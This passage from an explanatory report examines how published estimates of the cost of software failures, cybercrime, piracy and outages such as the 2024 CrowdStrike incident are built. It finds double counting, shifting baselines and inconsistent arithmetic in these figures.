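| Category | 2018 report | 2018, restated in 2020 | 2020 report | 2022, by stated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational failures | 1,110 | 1,275 | 1,560 | 1,800 |
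| Legacy systems | 635 | 635 | 520 | 520 |
| Unsuccessful projects | 178 | 178 | 260 | 260 |
| Finding and fixing bugs | 500 | 500 | 607 | 607 |
| Technical debt | 540 | 1,145 | 1,310 | 1,520 |
| Sum of all five | 2,960 | 3,730 | 4,260 | 4,710 |
| Sum of the first three | 1,920 | 2,090 | 2,340 | 2,580 |
| Published total | 2,840 | 2,100 | 2,080 | 2,410 |

In 2018, Krasner assumed "for simplification" that no cost appeared in more than one category, so he called the total a potential upper bound. Later in the same report, he allowed for overlap between legacy systems and operational failures. He calculated that together they cost $1.76 trillion with no overlap and $1.1 trillion with complete overlap, and he used the midpoint, $1.43 trillion. The midpoint is a reasonable guess when there is no evidence about the amount of overlap, but a total that includes it is no longer an upper bound.

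Krasner then listed $0.8 trillion for problems found before release and $0.54 trillion for technical debt. Added to the $1.43 trillion, these make $2.77 trillion, not the published $2.84 trillion. The items he listed under the $0.8 trillion also add up to only $0.68 trillion. He may have counted the $300 billion he described as "at risk" in failing projects instead of the $177.5 billion he estimated was actually lost. Using $0.68 trillion lowers the total to $2.65 trillion.

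The percentages in his chart fit a third total, $2.96 trillion, which is the sum of the five categories. The discrepancies between the totals are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, but his "upper bound" is about $120 billion less than that sum.

Two years later, CISQ called the assumption that the categories didn't overlap "knowingly incorrect" and revised the 2018 total to $2.1 trillion. It excluded technical debt, which it considered a future cost, and bug fixing, which it said other categories already included. The remaining three categories add up to $2.09 trillion.

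CISQ published a 2020 total of $2.08 trillion, although the three categories in it add up to $2.34 trillion. The total is lower because CISQ thought that legacy problems and operational failures might overlap, so it halved the legacy figure to $260 billion. Its executive summary still gives the legacy contribution as the full $520 billion, and the explanation comes 20 pages later.

CISQ gave no evidence for the 50 percent. The result is again the midpoint between two totals, $2.34 trillion if the three categories don't overlap and $1.82 trillion if all legacy costs are also failure costs. In an appendix to the same report, CISQ dismissed this overlap for 2018, arguing that only 2 to 4 percent of maintenance fixes introduce new defects and that most of those defects are not severe.

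This inconsistency changes the trend. On CISQ's revised figures, the cost of poor software quality fell slightly, from $2.1 trillion in 2018 to $2.08 trillion in 2020. Without the deduction in either year, it rose by 12 percent. With the deduction in both years, it rose by 18 percent.

CISQ left out the $607 billion for bug fixing to avoid double counting, but this is only partly justified. Some of that cost is already in CISQ's legacy figure, which includes time spent correcting defects as waste. But the cost of fixing a bug before release, on a project that finishes on time and within budget, isn't in any of the other three categories. If none of the $607 billion overlapped with the rest, the sum without technical debt would be $2.95 trillion.

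For 2022, CISQ assumed no growth in any area except operational failures. That gives a total of $2.58 trillion, or $2.32 trillion if it halved the legacy figure again, but the published total is $2.41 trillion. Multiplying the 2020 total by 1.16 gives the published total, and the same factor turns the 2020 technical debt of $1.31 trillion into the published $1.52 trillion. CISQ may therefore have raised both numbers by a single rate instead of using the method in its appendix.

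CISQ's choice of an American share for operational failures is a bigger weakness of these totals than overlap. Operational failures make up two thirds of the $2.34 trillion, so even complete overlap could reduce it by no more than a third, to $1.56 trillion. Any of the other four shares CISQ used would have reduced it by more.

### Technical debt in an annual total

The $540 billion of technical debt in Krasner's 2018 total is based on an analysis by CAST, a company that examines software for structural flaws. CAST studied 1,400 applications with 550 million lines of code and put the average cost of repairing their serious flaws at $3.61 per line. Two ways of extrapolating from this work to a national figure gave results that differed by a factor of more than three.

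CISQ estimated American technical debt in two ways. First, it multiplied a rounded $4 of debt per line by an estimated 1.455 trillion lines of code worldwide and assigned 31 percent of the result to the United States, which gave $1.8 trillion. Second, it took an earlier estimate of $500 billion of debt worldwide in 2011 and assumed that the debt doubled every four years. This gave $1.75 trillion by 2018, with an American share of $540 billion.

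Krasner used the lower figure in 2018. In 2020, CISQ "split the difference" and put the debt for 2018 at $1.145 trillion, more than twice the amount in the original total. The midpoint of $540 billion and $1.8 trillion is $1.17 trillion, but the published number is exactly halfway between $540 billion and $1.75 trillion. CISQ therefore seems to have averaged an American figure with the world figure from which it was derived.

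An annual total could properly include the debt's growth during that year, because this is the repair work companies newly postponed. By CISQ's figures, the debt rose by $165 billion between 2018 and 2020, or about $83 billion a year, which is less than a sixth of the $540 billion Krasner included for a single year. The growth figure is weak, because CISQ derived it from an assumed increase in the amount of code rather than from new measurements.

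Even the yearly increase in technical debt could overlap with other losses. Krasner described technical debt as covering only flaws that are highly likely to cause severe business disruption. A company that repairs such a flaw in time pays for the repair and avoids the disruption. Adding the cost of repairing every flaw to the cost of the failures they cause therefore counts both the repair and the disruption it would have prevented. Krasner also noted that companies often replace old systems without paying off the debt in them.

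CISQ was right to remove technical debt from its total in 2020, but its sponsor, Synopsys (2021), announced the $2.08 trillion total as including it.

### A study that refused to give a total

Cybercrime researchers have tried a different approach. In 2011, the security consultancy Detica estimated in a report for the British government that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Companies supposedly lost £21 billion of this to espionage and stolen business secrets. The estimate "was greeted with derision", according to *Debunking cybercrime myths*, a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper by some of the researchers who later checked it. The chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence had asked the researchers for more defensible numbers.

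Their answer came from Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), who sorted costs under four headings:

- Criminal revenue is what criminals take in, before their expenses.
- Direct losses are what victims lose, including the time they spend putting things right.
- Indirect losses arise because a type of crime exists, whether or not a given attack succeeds. One example is the revenue banks miss when customers distrust online banking.
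- Defence costs cover prevention and enforcement, from antivirus software to police work.

They then defined a sum:

**cost to society = direct losses + indirect losses + defence costs**

The formula leaves criminal revenue out of the sum because it is largely the same money that victims lost. The formula still counts stolen money as a cost, although theft is a transfer. An economist who wants to exclude stolen money can subtract criminal revenue, but only because the framework lists that revenue separately.

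Listing the categories separately also shows how poorly criminals' earnings measure the harm. One botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million. The world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam that year. A third of that, in line with the botnet's share of spam, is over 100 times what its owners earned.

Botnets also create a risk of double counting, because criminals use the same network for several crimes. If cleaning up a botnet costs $30 million and an analyst counts the full amount under each of phishing, spam and fake antivirus software, the total will be $90 million. Anderson and colleagues avoided this by putting shared infrastructure like botnets in its own section and counting its costs once.

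They estimated costs for Britain and for the world, often scaling one from the other using Britain's 5 percent share of world GDP. They warned readers to treat world figures scaled from British data with the utmost caution. The table groups their British estimates. They state the $170 million sum themselves, and the other sums come from adding up their individual items.

| Group | Largest items | Sum for Britain |
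|---|---|---|
| New computer crimes | Advance-fee fraud, $50 million; banks' technical defences, $50 million | $0.17 billion |
| Crimes that computers have changed, such as card fraud | Merchants' lost business, $1.6 billion; consumers' lost confidence, $0.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Shared infrastructure | Cleaning up infected computers, $0.5 billion; firms' general defences, $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
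| Traditional fraud that people now commit online | Tax fraud, $12 billion; welfare fraud, $1.9 billion | $13.9 billion |

Anderson and colleagues printed no totals in their table because they thought it would be "entirely misleading". They feared that others would quote the totals without the caveats, and many of the items were extremely rough. Adding up everything gives about $18.4 billion, three quarters of which is tax and welfare fraud. Leaving out those traditional crimes gives $4.5 billion, and counting only new computer crimes gives $0.17 billion. Someone could call any of the three "the cost of cybercrime", and the largest is more than 100 times the smallest.

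The least reliable estimates would also dominate the total. Anderson and colleagues considered the welfare figure robust, but civil servants disputed the tax fraud figure. If tax fraud were 10 percent higher than estimated, the total would rise by $1.2 billion, which is seven times the cost of all the new computer crimes.

They gave rough amounts per citizen instead of a total. Traditional frauds cost each person a few hundred dollars a year, while card fraud and similar crimes cost a few tens of dollars. Common new scams each earned criminals tens of cents per person, or perhaps a couple of dollars combined, but the indirect and defence costs of these scams were at least ten times as much. They concluded that countries should probably spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and much more on catching criminals.

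The 2019 update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found the same pattern after seven years in which phones had replaced PCs and many services had moved to the cloud. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments. A single total would have shown only the doubling. The update also had to settle whether NotPetya, malicious software that state actors released, causing large losses at some companies, counted as cybercrime. According to *Research Redux*, a summary by the cyber insurer Coalition, the update covers 22 crimes and focuses on those that hurt individuals rather than corporations. It therefore says less about the corporate losses that made up most of Detica's estimate.

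### What is lost without a total

A government dividing a budget between cybercrime, burglary and road safety needs to know roughly how large each problem is. The amounts per citizen partly meet that need, but a minister would have to add them up to compare cybercrime with anything else. The ministry had asked for better numbers, and a table of more than twenty items is hard to use in a budget meeting or a newspaper headline.

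Other organisations did publish totals. *Net Losses*, by the security company McAfee and the Washington think tank CSIS, put the yearly global cost of cybercrime at more than $400 billion, within a range of $375 billion to $575 billion. The estimate combines direct losses, indirect losses and missed opportunities. By 2020 the two organisations' figure had passed $1 trillion, according to Dark Reading's *Global Cybercrime Losses Cross $1 Trillion Mark* (2020). The article called this a 50 percent increase on the $600 billion of two years earlier, although a rise from $600 billion to $1 trillion is 67 percent. Totals still circulated when more careful researchers refused to publish one, but they came from people who were less careful about what they added.

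Leaving out the total also doesn't stop numbers from changing as people repeat them. Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, gave defence costs in a set of slides as about $100 per person. The infrastructure costs in the 2012 table are only about $20 per person in Britain. Clayton may have meant to give just an order of magnitude, but a reader who saw only the slides would remember a figure five times as high.

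Still, the separate figures support a conclusion that a total would have hidden. If people buy more antivirus software and thieves steal as much as before, the cost to society goes up. Someone who sees only the higher total may take it as a reason to buy even more antivirus software, although the breakdown suggests that the extra spending achieved nothing. Techdirt made a related point in its criticism of Sessions. It recalled reports from the 1990s that computers had not raised productivity, and argued that many businesses had gained from them but that a few large companies' failed installations had cancelled out those gains in the aggregate.

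Along with a total, authors can publish the categories, the overlap they assumed, and the lowest and highest sums those categories allow. For 2020, CISQ could have printed a range of $1.56 trillion to $2.95 trillion beside its $2.08 trillion total, and stated on the same page that it had halved the legacy figure based on a guess.

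## Choosing what to compare the harm with

Even if analysts count no harm twice, their total depends on what they compare the failing technology with. There are four main choices: technology that never fails, the best feasible improvement, the older technology or manual work that the system replaced, and no technology at all.

Suppose a ferry company sells tickets through a booking system that costs $100,000 a year to run. Its failures cost another $500,000, so the company pays $600,000 in all. The table compares this total with what the company would pay under each baseline.

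| Baseline | Yearly cost under the baseline | Harm from the present system |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect technology: the same system without failures | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Best feasible improvement: a better system that costs $250,000 to run and $200,000 in failures | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| Manual work: telephone clerks who cost $700,000 in wages and $200,000 in mistakes | $900,000 | −$300,000 |
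| No technology: passengers queue at the quay, and those who give up cost the company $2 million in profit | $2,000,000 | −$1,400,000 |

The system fails equally often in every row, yet the result ranges from a harm of $500,000 to a benefit of $1.4 million. The result also depends on which costs the analyst compares. An analyst who compares the system's failures with the clerks' mistakes but ignores the wages finds a harm of $300,000 instead of a benefit of $300,000.

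A regulator deciding whether to require better booking systems needs the second row. The company needs the third row to judge whether it was right to replace its clerks, and a similar comparison matters for AI systems that take over work from people. None of the headline figures from NIST, Sessions, Tricentis or CISQ compares software with what it replaced.

Krasner's 2018 report uses the strictest baseline, comparing real IT systems with perfect ones. Its definition also covers "related processes", and it lists staff turnover, poor teamwork and lost market opportunities among the hidden costs. The comparison is therefore with a company that has perfect software and perfect management. Yet Krasner describes good software as causing few serious problems, rather than none, so a program he considers good could still add to the cost of poor quality.

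A feasible baseline is harder to define because someone has to judge what is achievable. One approach is to use another product's failure rate. NIST quotes a finding by the magazine *PC World* that about 22 percent of personal computers broke down each year, compared with 8 percent of refrigerators. If computers could match refrigerators, nearly two thirds of those breakdowns would be avoidable. But refrigerators do one job and their owners don't install new programs on them, so 8 percent may be too low a rate to expect of computers.

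### What better testing could save

NIST's $59.5 billion estimate compares actual costs with what they would be if developers caught every bug immediately. To estimate the feasible saving of $22.2 billion, RTI asked developers what better testing tools would save them, and users what they would save if their software had half as many bugs.

Switching from one baseline to the other divides the total by 2.7. Uncertainty about losses in the service industries that RTI did not survey has a smaller effect, since the high total is 1.8 times the low one.

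The feasible share of the saving also varies between groups, as RTI's results for the two sectors it surveyed show.

| Group | Saving if developers catch every bug at once | Feasible saving | Feasible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of design software | $373 million | $158 million | 42% |
| Developers of financial software, routers and switches | $2,337 million | $1,200 million | 51% |
| Car companies | $1,230 million | $377 million | 31% |
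| Aerospace companies | $237 million | $55 million | 23% |
| Banks and credit unions | $1,006 million | $312 million | 31% |

Halving the bugs saves users less than a third of what bugs cost them, probably because some costs barely depend on the number of bugs. A bank that keeps a backup system in case of a crash needs it whether it expects 40 crashes or 20. An analyst who assumed that half the bugs meant half the cost would put the national saving for users at about $19 billion, compared with RTI's $11.7 billion.

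Even the $22.2 billion may overstate the net gain, because RTI's questions, as it describes them, covered what companies would save but not what the better tools or software would cost.

The baseline behind the $59.5 billion is also less strict than Krasner's. RTI assumed that programmers would make the same number of mistakes and that only the time of discovery would change. Krasner mentions NIST's estimate of just under 1 percent of GDP and asks how that had changed in 16 years. Comparing the two estimates cannot answer that question, because part of the difference between them comes from the baselines rather than from any change in software.

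### Maintenance that no system could avoid

CISQ's (2021) estimate of $520 billion for legacy systems in 2020 also depends on what counts as avoidable. CISQ started with $1.6 trillion of American IT spending and assigned 75 percent of it, or $1.2 trillion, to existing systems. It considered up to two thirds of this to be "waste" and gave a range of $240 billion to $800 billion, of which $520 billion is the midpoint.

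The range means that between 20 and 67 percent of the money is wasted. Synopsys reported a fall from $635 billion in 2018, but that fall is only about a fifth of the width of the range. CISQ counted the other 25 percent of IT spending as development, so its legacy category seems to include everything except new projects, even the running costs of a system installed last year.

Krasner himself noted in 2018 that software "doesn't wear out but does require maintenance". A flawless payroll program still needs changes when the government alters a tax rate, the employer opens an office abroad, or the operating system changes. Other maintenance corrects defects, which only perfect programmers could avoid. The time most likely to count as waste is spent working out what old, undocumented code does, although writing the documentation would have cost money too.

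Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on maintaining an old payroll system. Half goes on tax changes, security updates and new hardware, and half on fixing defects and deciphering old code. A new system would cut spending on defects and deciphering code to $200,000 a year, but it would cost $2 million and last ten years, adding $200,000 a year. The old system therefore wastes $500,000 a year compared with perfect software, but $100,000 a year compared with its replacement.

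Even that assumes the replacement project succeeds. If one attempt in five fails completely, the expected cost of a working replacement rises to $2.5 million and the yearly gain falls to $50,000. That failure rate is close to the 19 percent of projects that Standish recorded as cancelled in 2020.

The choice matters less for CISQ's headline figure, because CISQ halved the legacy cost before adding it. Using the low or high end of the range instead of the midpoint changes the 2020 total from the published $2.08 trillion to $1.94 trillion or $2.22 trillion.

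### Why the best level of quality leaves some failures

Preventing failures costs money, and each further improvement usually costs more than the last. In the simplest economic model, a company chooses the level of quality *q* that minimises

**total cost(q) = prevention cost(q) + expected loss(q)**

At the best level of spending on prevention, one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Beyond that level, each additional dollar saves less than a dollar. The next table shows an invented company that would lose $1 million a year without prevention. Each $100,000 it spends on prevention halves the remaining loss.

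| Prevention | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| $200,000 | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| $300,000 | $125,000 | $425,000 |
| $400,000 | $62,500 | $462,500 |
| $500,000 | $31,250 | $531,250 |

The company does best at the level where it spends $300,000 and accepts failures that cost $125,000. An analyst who compares this level with having no failures will still report a harm of $125,000, although trying to remove that harm would leave the company worse off. If the company spends only $100,000, its failures cost $500,000, but moving to the best level would save it only $175,000 overall. The harm measured against having no failures is then almost three times the avoidable harm.

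NIST's study contains a version of this model, in which a developer minimises the combined cost of testing before sale and service after it. RTI used a second baseline because removing every error before release might not be "feasible or cost effective". The study also quotes an estimate that debugging, testing and verification already account for 50 to 75 percent of a typical commercial developer's costs, so the last few bugs could be very expensive to find.

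But the best level can change. If new tools halved the cost of prevention, the company in the table would spend $200,000 on it and lose $62,500 to failures, reducing its total cost from $425,000 to $262,500. Remaining failures can therefore justify investing in research on better tools, which was NIST's purpose, even when a company would not benefit from doing more testing with the tools it has.

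The best choice for the developer may also be bad for everyone else. NIST names vendors' limited liability as one cause of poor software quality. If customers bear three quarters of the losses in the table and cannot claim them back, the developer minimises its own costs by spending only $100,000. Losses then total $500,000, and the developer pays $125,000 of that.

Krasner accepts that quality involves trade-offs, and he has some evidence that many companies are far from the best trade-off. He reports that the cost of quality, which includes prevention as well as failures, reaches 60 percent or more of development costs at organisations that don't know how to improve. If most companies are like that, much of the harm is avoidable, but CISQ's headline figures leave out prevention, so they can't be used to estimate how much.

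### Lost sales and delayed sales

The cost of an outage is often given as the revenue a company normally takes in per hour, multiplied by the hours its systems are down. This treats every sale that doesn't happen during the outage as lost forever, and every dollar of revenue as profit. A better estimate is

**loss = revenue per hour × hours down × (1 − share recovered later) × margin**

The margin is the part of each extra dollar of sales that the company keeps after paying for things like stock and postage. Rent and salaries stay the same during an outage, so they don't reduce the loss.

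Suppose an online clothes shop takes $50,000 an hour and its website is down for four hours. The usual method gives a loss of $200,000. If 60 percent of the customers return later and buy what they wanted, the lost sales are $80,000. With a margin of 30 percent, the shop loses $24,000 in profit, or 12 percent of the usual estimate.

The result varies greatly between businesses. The table uses invented but plausible rates for four companies that each normally take in $200,000 during the affected hours.

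| Business | Sales recovered later | Margin | Lost profit | Share of normal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture shop | 90% | 30% | $6,000 | 3% |
| Clothes shop | 60% | 30% | $24,000 | 12% |
| Meal delivery | 20% | 25% | $40,000 | 20% |
| Cinema chain | 10% | 90% | $162,000 | 81% |

If a furniture website is down on Tuesday, most people who wanted a sofa will still buy one later, but a cinema can't sell Saturday's empty seats on Sunday. The cinema also saves almost nothing when customers stay away, because it still has to show the film.

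CISQ's estimate for Amazon's 40-minute outage in 2013 was $4.8 million, or $120,000 a minute. That rate comes to $63 billion a year, roughly Amazon's annual sales at the time, so the estimate appears to be normal revenue for 40 minutes. If half the customers ordered later and the margin was 25 percent, the lost profit was $600,000.

A delayed transaction has a cost, but usually a much smaller one than a lost transaction. NIST lists the two separately in its survey of banks. If a bug holds up a $10,000 payment for a day, the interest at 5 percent a year is $1.37. A late fee or a missed deadline could make the delay far more expensive, but it would seldom cost the whole $10,000.

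Losses can exceed a revenue-per-hour estimate, however, because the formula leaves out repairs, refunds and customers who never come back. Suppose the clothes shop's outage affects 2,000 customers and 100 of them leave for good. If each would have brought in $400 of future profit, the shop loses another $40,000, which is more than the profit it lost on the day. Much of that $40,000 is a transfer to other shops rather than a loss to the economy.

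### When every pirated copy was a lost sale

The software industry used a similar shortcut to estimate what illegal copying cost it. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, worked with the market research firm IDC, which estimated how many programs people had installed on personal computers and subtracted the number they had acquired legally. The rest were pirated copies, and BSA calculated

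**losses = pirated copies × average price**

With this formula, BSA (2009) put losses for 2008 at $53.0 billion worldwide and $9.1 billion in the United States, where it estimated that 20 percent of installed software was pirated. The average price accounted for bulk licences and free programs, so it was lower than the shop price. But the baseline assumed that everyone who pirated a program would otherwise have bought it.

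If *p* is the share of software that is pirated, BSA's formula is equivalent to

**losses = legal sales × p / (1 − p)**

Losses are a quarter of legal sales at a piracy rate of 20 percent, and 11.5 times legal sales at 92 percent, BSA's rate for Bangladesh. BSA's estimated loss of $102 million there implies that customers who spent about $9 million on software would have spent $111 million without piracy. BSA also wrote that cutting piracy in Georgia by five percentage points would double legal sales. Georgia's rate was 95 percent, so this is true only if a sale replaces every pirated copy that disappears.

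Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditing agency, to report on attempts to measure the effects of piracy and counterfeiting. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2010) identifies the substitution rate, the share of buyers who would otherwise have bought the genuine product, as an assumption that can have an enormous effect on the result. Counting each copy as one lost sale is justified only if the copy is almost as good as the original, the buyer pays the full retail price and the buyer doesn't know it is a fake. The last two conditions don't hold for someone who knowingly installs a free copy of an expensive program.

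GAO called BSA's data "enviable", but experts it interviewed were concerned that BSA assumed each pirated copy replaced one purchase, and about how it extended its results to countries it had not surveyed. GAO described a survey of American students by Rob and Waldfogel, in which five music downloads replaced only one purchase. At that rate, BSA's American losses would be $1.8 billion instead of $9.1 billion. This calculation is only an illustration, because GAO warned that the students did not represent the general population, and they were copying albums rather than business software.

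The same survey shows how much the estimate of harm depends on whose gains and losses are included. Downloading reduced spending by $25 per student but gave each student an extra $70 of benefit, meaning the value of the music to them beyond what they paid for it. In the short run, the students gained more than the record companies lost. Over a longer period, lower sales could discourage people from making new music, but the survey did not measure that effect.

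The choice of price can affect an estimate even more than substitution. In 2009, US customs officers seized a shipment of counterfeit sunglasses with an estimated domestic value of $12,146. At the manufacturer's suggested retail price, they were worth $7.9 million, 650 times as much. GAO also found that studies using economic multipliers to estimate wider damage left out what buyers did with the money they saved, most of which they could spend on other things.

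GAO could not trace three widely quoted estimates to any data. One of them, from the FBI, was that counterfeiting cost American businesses $200 billion to $250 billion a year. GAO concluded that the net effect on the economy was difficult or impossible to measure, and it made no estimate of its own. But it considered the problem sizeable, based on research in particular industries.

A month later, BSA (2010) renamed its main figure from "losses" to the "commercial value" of unlicensed software. It now explained that ending piracy would not increase sales by the full $51.4 billion it had calculated for 2009, because some users would not replace their copies with paid versions. BSA did not mention GAO, so it is unclear whether the review prompted the change. It did defend the link between piracy and sales, reporting that people generally spend more on software relative to hardware as piracy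 falls. This is evidence that some unlicensed copies replace sales, but not that all of them do.

The new name was an improvement, since calculating a market value doesn't require assuming what would have happened without piracy. But BSA still headlined its press release "$51 Billion Worth of Software Theft", and readers could easily mistake that figure for the industry's loss.

BSA also hired two professors at the University of California, Irvine, Vijay Gurbaxani and Vidyanand Choudhary, to assess its method. In a statement in BSA's *Shadow Market* (2012), they called it "rigorous and well-designed" and considered its estimates of piracy rates and commercial value reliable, particularly in larger markets. They did not discuss how many users of unlicensed copies would otherwise have paid for the software, which was the main weakness of the earlier loss figures. BSA kept the same calculation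 after renaming the figure, and its *Methodology* for the 2017 survey still multiplies unlicensed copies by the average price.

According to *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics*, industry piracy statistics are the key evidence when the US Trade Representative reviews how well other countries protect intellectual property. Countries that do badly in the review can face trade sanctions.

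## Estimates for single events and how they can be checked

Estimates of the harm from a single large software failure can be checked against records, whereas nobody keeps accounts of all such failures in a country. Companies report the effect on their profits, insurers receive claims, and official statistics show any drop in output. Analysts published estimates within days or weeks of three recent events: the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, and the 2025 cyber attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR).

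### What CrowdStrike's faulty update cost

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. It released a fix within about an hour, but many organisations needed days to recover.

Five days later, Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, published the best-known estimate. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers only the largest American companies by revenue and excludes Microsoft. The full report, *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), counts 124 of the other 499 companies as affected and estimates their average loss at $44 million. The estimated losses were $1.94 billion for healthcare companies, $1.15 billion for banks and about $860 million for six airlines.

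Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate consists of lost revenue and added expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix did not explain its model, so it is unclear whether it subtracted sales that customers only postponed. That could matter most in healthcare, the sector with the largest loss, because a hospital that delays a knee operation by two weeks usually still gets paid for it.

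Parametrix published some of its monitoring data. Of the 6,000 technology companies it tracks, 700 reported a service interruption on the day of the outage, compared with about 300 on a normal workday. The outage therefore accounts for roughly 400 of the reports. But Parametrix found that software companies were among the least affected, so their reports are weak evidence of what hospitals and banks lost.

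The estimate also leaves out everyone outside the Fortune 500 and losses that spread from one company to another. CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 customers, according to *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) by Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers. The worldwide loss could be well above $5.4 billion even if Parametrix overestimated the losses of the companies it counted.

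### What the airlines reported

Delta, which cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, disclosed enough to allow a partial check. Delta Air Lines (2024) reported $380 million in lost revenue, mainly from refunds and compensation, and $170 million in other costs, such as customers' expenses and crew. It also saved $50 million on fuel:

**$380 million + $170 million − $50 million = $500 million**

Delta's loss makes up 58 percent of Parametrix's total for the six airlines. For that total to be right, the other five must have lost $360 million between them. That is possible, but at least two of them also gained from the outage.

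Southwest Airlines' *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the US financial regulator, attributes about one percentage point of growth in revenue per seat-mile to passengers whose flights on other airlines had been cancelled. Southwest Airlines (2024) later reported revenue of $6.9 billion for the quarter, so the gain was nearly $70 million. Bloomberg's *Alaska Air Raises Profit Outlook on Demand, Lower Fuel Costs* (2024) reports that Alaska Air also earned extra revenue that July because of the disruption. If Southwest and Alaska broke even overall, the other three airlines would have had to lose an average of $120 million each.

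Part of the airlines' lost revenue was therefore a transfer to competitors. An estimate of the harm to the economy should subtract their gains, net of the cost of carrying the extra passengers.

Airline accounts don't include the time passengers lost. If each cancelled Delta flight had 120 passengers who lost eight hours apiece, and an hour was worth $25 to them, the delays cost them $168 million. Delta's compensation covered some of this, so adding $168 million to Delta's $500 million would count part of the loss twice.

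Even Delta's $380 million figure is partly a judgement about what would have happened without the outage. The company can record its refunds exactly, but it has to estimate the ticket sales it lost. Its total revenue for the quarter was 1 percent higher than a year earlier, so a simple comparison of the two quarters would show no loss.

Delta's accounts make Parametrix's airline figure believable, but airlines make up only 16 percent of the $5.4 billion total. The accounts can't confirm the figures for healthcare and banking, which make up 57 percent.

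### What insurers expected to pay

Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover 10 to 20 percent of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. It took this range from unnamed "past studies" and explained that large companies bear much of a loss before their insurance pays, and that their policies have low limits. Other companies estimated the cost with models of cyber disasters.

| Estimator | Range | Scope |
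|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | $0.54–1.08 billion | Insured losses of Fortune 500 companies |
| CyberCube | $0.4–1.5 billion | Insured losses worldwide |
| Guy Carpenter | $0.3–1 billion | Insured losses worldwide |
| Coalition | $0.27–0.96 billion | Losses in the insurer's own model |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1–3 billion | Economic losses, insured or not |

Coalition's range comes from Carrier Management (2024), and Cyence's comes from Guy Carpenter's comparison of models. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, includes claims on CrowdStrike's own insurance in its figure.

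Guy Carpenter described its method in the most detail. It searched model vendors' catalogues for hypothetical disasters that resembled the outage, then adjusted them for the affected Windows versions, CrowdStrike's market share and the length of the disruption. It counted only lost business at companies that the outage hit directly or through a supplier. It treated most other costs as negligible because there was no stolen data to investigate and no ransom to pay.

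The overlap between the ranges is less reassuring than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Guy Carpenter built its estimate with other vendors' tools. The one range for total economic loss, Cyence's $1 billion to $3 billion, also conflicts with Parametrix's estimate. Guy Carpenter compared Cyence's range with worldwide insurance premiums, which suggests that the range covers worldwide losses. Yet even its upper end is well below what Parametrix estimated 124 American companies had lost.

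Insured losses are much smaller than economic losses partly because policies typically exclude the first 4 to 12 hours of an interruption. Suppose a garden centre loses $2,000 an hour during an outage, and its policy doesn't cover losses during an eight-hour waiting period. A ten-hour outage costs it $20,000, of which the insurer pays $4,000. A seven-hour outage costs it $14,000, and the insurer pays nothing.

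A total of all insurance claims could show which estimated range of insured losses was closest. According to Artemis, the data service PCS began collecting insurers' figures for the CrowdStrike outage. PERILS runs a similar index of American cyber losses and updates each event for up to three years, but only subscribers can see the results. The public evidence is less precise. In Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*, industry sources describe the financial effect on insurers as negligible. That fits the lower ends of the ranges better than CyberCube's upper end of $1.5 billion, which would have been 10 percent of a year's premiums.

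Even an exact claims total would not establish the economic loss, because the estimate also depends on what share of the loss was insured. If insurers had paid $500 million, Parametrix's assumed share of 10 to 20 percent would imply a total loss of $2.5 billion to $5 billion. But Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports a finding by the broker Willis that insurance covered a large majority of cyber losses. With a share that high, the same $500 million would imply a total loss of less than $1 billion.

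The first estimate still became the accepted one. A year later, the insurer Tokio Marine HCC put the loss from the outage at about $5.4 billion, according to Insurance Insider's *CrowdStrike financial loss estimated at $5.4bn*. That estimate was made five days after the outage and covered only part of the Fortune 500, but it was now being cited as the cost of the whole event.

### The Amazon outage and the hourly rate

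On 20 October 2025, two automated systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, tried to update the same data at once. The resulting outage lasted up to 12 hours and disrupted services such as Snapchat, Venmo and Coinbase. Three days later, CyberCube estimated that the outage would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million.

The upper end of CyberCube's range is 15 times the lower end. CyberCube expected most outcomes to fall near the lower end and set the upper end high to allow for information that might still emerge, so the midpoint, about $310 million, would be a poor summary. Insurance Journal (2025) nevertheless began its report by saying that losses "could eclipse $580 million". To do so, losses would have to come within $1 million of the top of the range or exceed it.

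CyberCube also said the outage would cost insurers a low- to mid-single-digit percentage of their premiums. The upper estimate of $581 million is 3.9 percent of the $15 billion in premiums it had used for CrowdStrike, but the lower estimate of $38 million is only 0.25 percent. The description therefore fits the upper end, which CyberCube considered less likely.

The range works out at $540 to $8,300 for each of the nearly 70,000 organisations affected, which is low, but it includes only what insurers would pay. Actuarial Review reports that cover for failures at a supplier often has a waiting period of eight hours or more, which would exclude most of a 12-hour outage. CyberCube also expected Amazon to reimburse customers and thought some companies would not bother to claim. Reimbursement reduces the insured loss but not the loss to the economy, because it only moves the loss from the customer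 to Amazon.

Press coverage of the outage gave far more alarming figures. One headline, listed among Actuarial Review's sources, put the cost to major companies at "millions per hour". That could imply very different totals, depending on whether it means all the companies together or each one. If all the affected companies together lost $5 million an hour, a 12-hour outage cost them $60 million. If each of the 2,000 large organisations that CyberCube counted lost $1 million an hour, the same outage cost $24 billion, or 41 times the top of CyberCube's range.

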